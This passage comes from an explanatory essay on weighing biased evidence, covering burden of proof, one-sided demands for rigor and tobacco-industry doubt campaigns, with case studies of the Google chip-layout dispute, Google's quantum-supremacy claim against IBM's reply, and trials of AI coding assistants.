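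If the company refuses every such check and says the service was used competently only when defects fall, no result could contradict its claim, and the claim gives a buyer no information. If ordinary teams who follow the manual get no benefit, the advertised claim is false for them, even if the company's own engineers can make the service work.

### Who has to prove what

The company says its service reduces defects, so it has to supply evidence that raises a reader's confidence in that claim above 20%. A critic who says only that the company hasn't shown this can succeed by undercutting the company's evidence. A critic who says the service doesn't work is also making a claim, and needs a fair test with enough statistical power.

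Raising a mere possibility isn't adequate counter-evidence, whether it comes from a critic or the company. Any company that doesn't register its trials might have run others, and the usual discount on its claims already covers that. The critic needs evidence about this particular company, such as that it announced three trials and published one. Likewise, a company that responds to a failed trial by saying the testers might have set it up wrongly needs specific evidence about that trial's setup.

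Sometimes two equally good reports conflict. Pollock describes a room without windows, where one reliable person comes in and says it is raining and another says it isn't. He says the listener should withhold belief. In terms of probability, this means returning to the prior, which is 20% for the code-review service, not 50%. But a success and a failure in trials of the same size seldom cancel out. If both trials have 80% power, together they raise the probability from 20% to 46%, as they did for the rival vendor that published both its trials. A second failure would lower it to 15%.

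Defenders sometimes argue that a claim must be right because nobody has refuted it. Silence is evidence only if somebody would have spoken. Let q be the chance that somebody ran a fair trial with 80% power and would have published a failure. Then the silence has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.20 × q) / (1 − 0.95 × q)

If q is 5%, the ratio is 1.04, and a reader who thought the claim 50% likely to be true moves to 51%. The same reader moves to 63% if q is 50%, and to 85% if q is 90%. Where a company's contract forbids customers to publish test results, q is close to zero, so the absence of published counter-evidence barely supports the claim.

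### Demands that apply to one side only

Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes a common way of cheating, which is to apply a strict standard that may be reasonable in itself only to other people's claims. The ancient philosopher Heraclitus supposedly held that nobody can step in the same river twice, because everything changes. Alexander imagines him as a cattle thief who tells ranchers that they never owned the cow he took, since it is no longer the same cow. Yet when he puts his profits in the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him as the same person.

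Alexander's scientific example is an official who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find a benefit with a p-value below 0.05, the official asks for 0.01. When they reach 0.01, the official asks for a randomised trial, and when they run one, the official worries about unpublished trials. Each request is reasonable. But when somebody finds that the minimum wage made things slightly worse in six Ohio restaurants, a difference that isn't statistically significant, the official declares the question settled. If a study that small had 10% power to detect a benefit, failing to find one would lower an 80% belief in the benefit only to 79%.

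Strict standards are fine if a person applies them everywhere. Alexander does not object to a statistician who finds everything insufficiently rigorous. A demand can also be higher than usual without being isolated. The medical-device maker needs to be 98% sure before it drops its human reviewers because a recall would cost $5 million, and it would require the same certainty for any other product that could cause one.

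Companies have made such demands on purpose. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) examines how tobacco companies opposed a British plan to remove branding from cigarette packs. A review for the government had found 37 studies, most of them peer reviewed, suggesting that plain packs would be less appealing. Experts working for one company assessed 23 of these studies and judged them all unreliable. The four largest companies offered 77 items of their own evidence, but only 17 were about plain packs. At least 14 of those 17 had industry funding or links, and none had been peer reviewed.

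A critic who would call any study unreliable gives no information by calling 23 of them unreliable. The companies mainly demanded evidence of what smokers do when packs are plain, which nobody could collect until a country introduced plain packs. They also passed off missing evidence as evidence. One company pointed out that none of the main reasons people gave for quitting involved packaging, but the survey hadn't offered packaging as an answer. Ulucanlar and colleagues worked at a research centre on alcohol and tobacco and chose which critiques to examine closely, so their interpretation calls for a little caution, but the counts and the survey questions are easy to check.

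Tobacco companies also asked regulators to reject any study in which exposure less than doubled a risk. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, second-hand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3, so the rule would have excluded the evidence on both. The judges in the Bendectin case had a reason to ask for a doubling, because each family had to show what had injured one particular child, but a regulator doesn't have to explain individual cases. If second-hand smoke multiplies a risk by 1.2, then 1,000 of every 6,000 cases among people who breathe it would not have happened otherwise, even though nobody can say which. A flaw in a study can more easily produce a small increase than a large one, so regulators should ask for more studies when the increase is small, but a fixed threshold of 2 would exclude those studies however many there were.

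*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) quotes a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product", and traces the same approach through disputes about the environment. When scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, the physicist Fred Singer replied that skin cancer has many causes, including viruses and diet. That was true but irrelevant, because a thinner ozone layer would add cases to those from other causes. Singer also accused the scientists of exaggerating to win research grants, but Oreskes and Conway point out that scientists who mainly wanted grants would have said that the question needed more research. In September 1995, a few weeks before three chemists won the Nobel Prize for explaining ozone depletion, Singer told Congress that there was no scientific consensus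 on it.

Manufactured doubt is hard to tell from honest criticism by its style. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares five campaigns, including those of the tobacco, coal and sugar industries. It lists 28 tactics, five of which all the campaigns used, such as attacking the design of studies and recruiting respected supporters. But it covers only known offenders, and honest critics also use both of these tactics. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026) lists impossible expectations, such as a demand for complete certainty, among the marks of denialism. Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, says that it is always legitimate to reopen a debate when there are new data.

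Readers therefore do better to ask critics what result would satisfy them than to guess at their motives. An honest critic of the code-review service can answer, for example, that a registered trial with 100 teams would be enough. Someone who wants the doubt to continue has no answer, or changes it when the trial succeeds.

### A test for using one standard

A reader with the company's white paper in one hand and a rival's failed trial in the other can check for a double standard in four steps:

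1. Write down what each side claims, including the size of the effect, the version and the kind of team.
2. Imagine that the two results were reversed, and ask whether the same objections would still seem important.
3. Give both sides the same discount for the same freedom to choose their methods and hide results.
4. Ask both sides, before the next trial, which result would change their minds.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose both trials have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The company's hidden choices add 15 percentage points to the chance that its trial succeeds when the service is useless, and the rival's add 15 points to the chance that its trial fails when the service works. The table starts from a prior of 20%.

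| Whose evidence the reader discounts | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief that the service works |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company's | 0.84 | 17% |
| Both | 1.5 | 27% |
| Neither | 3.4 | 46% |
| Only the rival's | 5.9 | 60% |

A reader who is suspicious only of the company ends at 17%, while one who is suspicious only of the rival ends at 60% after reading the same two documents. Since the company and the rival both had something to sell, the reader should discount both documents and end at 27%.

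## How were disputes settled when both sides had something to gain?

A reader who discounts the code-review company's white paper and its rival's failed trial equally ends at 27%, a little above where they started. In real disputes, the two sides usually produce more evidence. The three disputes below concern chip design, quantum computing and AI coding tools, and each began with a striking result from a company that stood to gain from it.

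### Google's chip layouts

Large chips contain macros, which are big ready-made blocks such as memory. Engineers position these before software fits millions of small components around them, and bad positions lengthen wires and slow signals. Google researchers built a system that learns to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts towards those that score well. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to human ones on all key measures.

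The team trained the system on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, then tested it on five others. The system's worst timing violation was smaller than its competitors' on all five blocks, but it produced the shortest wires on only one. Google rents TPUs to cloud customers, and the two lead authors, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, later started a chip-design company.

The main test from outside Google came from the University of California, San Diego, where Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released. They found that human engineers, a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing generally did better than Google's method. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, shuffles the macros at random and gradually stops accepting changes that make the layout worse.

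Andrew Kahng's reputation was at stake on both sides of the dispute. His group had made RePlAce, one of the methods that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. But The Register (2023) reports that he had also been one of the paper's peer reviewers, and he wrote the commentary that *Nature* published alongside it. In September 2023 the journal warned readers that the paper's claims were in question and withdrew the commentary (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023).

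The other main critic, Igor Markov, works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that the paper had withheld key steps and used weak comparisons, and that two independent evaluations had shown Google's method to be inferior. One was the San Diego study. The other was an earlier, unpublished paper from inside Google, which Markov had co-written, according to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They also complain that he disclosed neither this nor his job in the version published in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), though the preprint does name his employer. The co-authorship, if they are right, matters more here than his salary, because it means that the unpublished paper and his article are not independent sources.

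Google had declined to publish the internal paper, saying its experiments didn't support its conclusions, and had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who worked on it. Chatterjee sued, alleging fraud, which the lead authors denied, and the lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a court declaration in which a Google investigator says Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted he had no evidence. Readers can therefore learn little about the technical question from the case.

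Google replied that the San Diego team had run the method wrongly. Disputes often stall here because of the experimenters' regress, but Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with changes to address each objection. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

| Google's objection to the 2023 study | What the San Diego team changed |
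|---|---|
| It skipped the practice on earlier chips | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and trained others |
| It used 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16 | Used 256 processes; kept 8 GPUs, citing a Google paper that recommended that set-up |
| It stopped training too early | Doubled the training and restarted runs that failed |
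| Its test chips used old manufacturing technology | Added tests at 7 nanometres, including Google's own public example |
| Nobody had peer reviewed it | Submitted the new study to a journal |

In the repeat, the San Diego team evidently set up Google's method properly. Their run scored 0.761 on a public test chip for which Google had published a score of 0.787 (lower is better). Simulated annealing scored 0.750 and needed 14% less wire.

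Across nine other combinations of chip and manufacturing technology, annealing gave shorter wires than Google's pre-trained model in seven, and Cadence's tool gave the shortest wires in eight. Google's method had lower total timing violations than annealing in six of the nine, which counts in its favour, although timing varied widely between runs. When the team trained the method nine times on one chip, the total violation ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. On another chip, Google's method used about 24 times as much computing as annealing.

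Cheng and colleagues also corrected one of their own findings in Google's favour. Google had used Synopsys software to create a starting arrangement of the components, a step missing from the *Nature* paper. In 2023 the team found that this arrangement shortened wires by up to 10%, a result Markov emphasised. With the newer code, the team found no such benefit. Their willingness to report this makes their other results easier to believe.

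Google's best evidence is private. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers used 10 of the system's layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method. They also report that in a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in 2020, their method beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If Google's method and the first tool were equally good, Google's would win at least 13 of the 17 decided comparisons only about 2.5% of the time. The result would be fairly strong evidence, but nobody outside Google can inspect the blocks, and licence agreements stopped Google from publishing the full comparison.

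Markov suggests in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Google might use an inferior method in production simply because it is Google's own. Goldie and colleagues answer that the company wouldn't risk a multi-billion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. This is a persuasive argument that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but annealing or a newer commercial tool might have produced better ones.

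*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the authors, which described the starting arrangement and named the method AlphaChip. Google also released the pre-trained model, but not the TPU blocks. Critics were not persuaded. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public test chips for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, but the company supplied none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people could not say the claims were wrong, but that Google could have published such results.

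Both sides have continued to argue. ACM is investigating the content and disclosures of Markov's article, according to a notice it has attached to the article. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of Google's results. A reader can reasonably conclude that the method is not a general advance over older ones, because it lost on most of the public tests. It is still unknown whether the method beats them on Google's own chips. Markov acknowledges that it might help when engineers revise the same design repeatedly, which is roughly what happens between TPU generations.

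### Google's quantum computer and IBM's reply

In October 2019 Frank Arute and colleagues at Google announced in *Nature* that their Sycamore processor had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take the best supercomputer about 10,000 years. Sycamore had 53 working qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. The task was to run a random sequence of operations on the qubits and sample the output a million times. It had no practical use, but success would show for the first time that a quantum computer could do something a conventional computer practically could not. Google stood to gain money, staff and prestige from being first.

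IBM was also building quantum computers, and it had built Summit, the supercomputer in Google's comparison. A draft of Google's article had leaked, and two days before *Nature* published the article, IBM researchers replied with an unreviewed paper, *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (2019). They wrote that Summit could do the task in "a matter of days", and IBM's accompanying blog post gave the figure as 2.5 days.

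Nobody disputed the 200 seconds. The companies disagreed about how long the calculation would take on Summit, where neither had run it. A full description of 53 qubits takes 2^53 numbers, or about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. Summit had less than 3 petabytes of main memory, so Google's estimate assumed a method that saves memory by repeating much of the work. Summit also had 250 petabytes of disk space, and IBM's researchers worked out how to keep the numbers there without slowing the calculation too much.

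IBM's estimate of 2.5 days was about 1.5 million times shorter than Google's 10,000 years. IBM was right to attack Google's figure, but 2.5 days is 1,080 times as long as the 200 seconds Google's processor took, so Google could still claim a large advantage in speed. Specialists could follow IBM's argument without trusting the company, but the 2.5 days remained an estimate because IBM never ran the simulation.

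Other researchers then did the calculation. In work posted in 2021, Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced about a million samples in 15 hours on 512 GPUs. Sycamore's output was mostly noise, with a fidelity (a measure of how closely the output matches an error-free run) of only about 0.2%. A simulation only had to match that fidelity, so they could skip most of the exact calculation, and their samples reached about 0.37%.

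Pan's earlier simulation was 270 times slower than Sycamore. In 2024 a group that included Pan used 1,432 GPUs to do the sampling about seven times as fast as Sycamore had. By then Google's own researchers had accepted that classical computers could match their 2019 experiment. In 2023 they estimated that Frontier, a newer supercomputer, could do so in about six seconds.

Classical computers also confirmed Google's claim about the quantum processor itself. Yong Liu and colleagues spent 8.5 days on a Chinese supercomputer checking Sycamore's original samples and found a fidelity of 0.19%, close to Google's estimate of 0.22%. Google's mistake was to overestimate how long classical computers would need for the same task.

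That estimate was fragile because it concerned the best method anyone could ever find, while Google could time only known methods. Anyone could refute it by finding a faster one, and researchers had good reason to try because they could publish the result. Google has since moved to larger processors, and in December 2024 it said that its Willow chip had taken under five minutes to do a similar task that would take Frontier 10^25 years. The margin is far larger, but this estimate is also based on known methods.

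### Whether AI tools speed up programmers

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In a controlled trial described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers from both companies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 95 programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, taking about 71 minutes on average instead of 161. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup was 21% to 89%.

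*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) soon used the number as the starting point for a much broader argument that Copilot's benefits were large and growing. As further evidence, it reported that users accepted about 30% of the suggestions, which it described as "real productivity gains". Acceptance is a poor measure of time saved, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and then spend longer fixing it than writing the code would have taken.

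The best-known contrary result came from METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's research speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR sells no coding tools, though a surprising result brings it attention.

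The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, their time had increased by 19%. That gap of 39 percentage points between belief and measurement is probably the most useful finding for a buyer, because vendors often quote satisfied users. If the code-review company's white paper says that customers feel more productive, a reader should give that little weight, even if every customer is sincere.

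The two trials can both be right, because they measured different work. The Copilot programmers wrote a small, standard program from scratch. METR's developers changed large, mature projects that they knew well, where the tool needed more context and could help less. If those results held for all work of each kind, a programmer who spent a quarter of the time on new, self-contained programs and the rest on familiar code would save about as much time as they lost (0.25 × 55.8% and 0.75 × 19% are both about 14%). A programmer who did more new work would save time overall.

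Other trials fill in the range between them.

| Trial | Who ran it | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, one small task | The seller, with a university | 55.8% less time |
| McKinsey, lab tasks | A consultancy, on more than 40 of its own developers | Savings of a similar size |
| ANZ Bank, six weeks | A customer | 42.36% faster |
| Field experiment at three companies | Academics and Microsoft researchers | 26% more tasks finished |
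| Google | Google, on its own engineers | About 21% faster |
| METR, 2025 | A nonprofit | 19% more time |

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, finds that every later study of a broader group showed a smaller effect than GitHub's. The largest field experiment in a peer-reviewed journal, by Cui and colleagues, found roughly half the effect, with 26% more tasks completed and the biggest gains among less experienced programmers. If people worked the same hours, that means about 21% less time per task, which matches the result of Google's trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports an effect twice as large as Google's at ANZ, a bank with no coding assistant to sell, whereas Google does sell AI tools. The kind of work seems to explain more of the variation than who ran the test.

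All these trials used tools that are now old. METR's developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, several generations behind current models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published its first results in February 2026. Tasks took developers from the first trial an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took new recruits an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

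METR warned that these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 14%.

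Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment. Its second trial is better evidence that the 2025 slowdown no longer applies to current tools than of how much those tools speed up work. The most dependable measurements show a speed-up of around 21%, but they are for earlier tools. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure for current tools is probably higher.

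### What would have predicted the outcomes

| | Chip layout | Quantum computing | AI coding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first party gained | Prestige, cloud sales | Prestige, investment | Copilot sales |
| What its opponents gained | Markov's employer sells rival software; Kahng had made a rival method | IBM builds quantum computers and supercomputers | METR gained attention |
| Peer review of the first claim | *Nature*, then a second review in 2024 | *Nature* | None before it became famous |
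| Evidence that moved opinion | Repeat tests on public chips | Simulations that researchers actually ran | Trials with other people and tasks |
| What is still open | Whether the method helps on Google's chips | Little about the 2019 claim | How much current tools help |

In all three cases the company's headline claim was too favourable to the company, so a reader who knew the parties' interests could have guessed which way the claim was likely to be wrong. The size of the error ranged from about a factor of two for Copilot to more than a factor of a million for the supercomputer. These cases can't show how often sellers exaggerate, because all three are famous disputes, and a seller's claim that held up would seldom have become one.

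Knowing what each side stood to gain would not have helped a reader decide which was right. IBM had as much reason as Google to mislead, and its objection was sound. Markov's employer competes with Google's free software, yet the San Diego tests support much of what he said about performance. A reader who dismissed IBM and Markov as rivals would have rejected good arguments, though the fact that Google was selling something would have been a bad reason to believe them.

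The original claims went wrong more predictably, by going beyond what had been tested. GitHub tested one task, but people quoted the result as if it applied to programming in general. Google's chip team tested a handful of blocks and claimed an advance in chip design. Its quantum team timed a few known methods and drew a conclusion about what supercomputers could do. A reader could have seen each of these gaps on the day of publication without knowing who paid for the work.

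Peer review did little to settle these disputes. *Nature*'s reviewers accepted the 10,000-year estimate, but IBM's unreviewed paper had undermined it before the article appeared. In the chip dispute, two peer-reviewed papers now contradict each other, and *Nature*'s second review didn't persuade the critics because it produced no new public test. Review was more useful to the San Diego team. Its reviewers asked for an extra experiment, and one of them independently reproduced some of the results. The Copilot trial's result became the standard figure for AI coding before any journal had reviewed it. The trial's weakness was its narrow task, which readers could see for themselves.

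How long each dispute lasted depended mostly on how much of the evidence outsiders could access. Google published the details of its quantum circuits, so anyone with enough computing power could try to simulate them, and within five years several groups had. Researchers can recruit their own programmers, so they have kept measuring coding tools with or without the vendors' help. But only Google has the TPU blocks, and an AI company may be the only one that knows the settings behind its benchmark scores.

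Google could end most of the chip dispute without revealing a design. Once both sides approved the settings, an outside engineer could run simulated annealing and a current commercial tool on the TPU blocks under a confidentiality agreement. With the tool maker's permission, the engineer could then publish only how often each method won, which is how Google scored its 2020 comparison.
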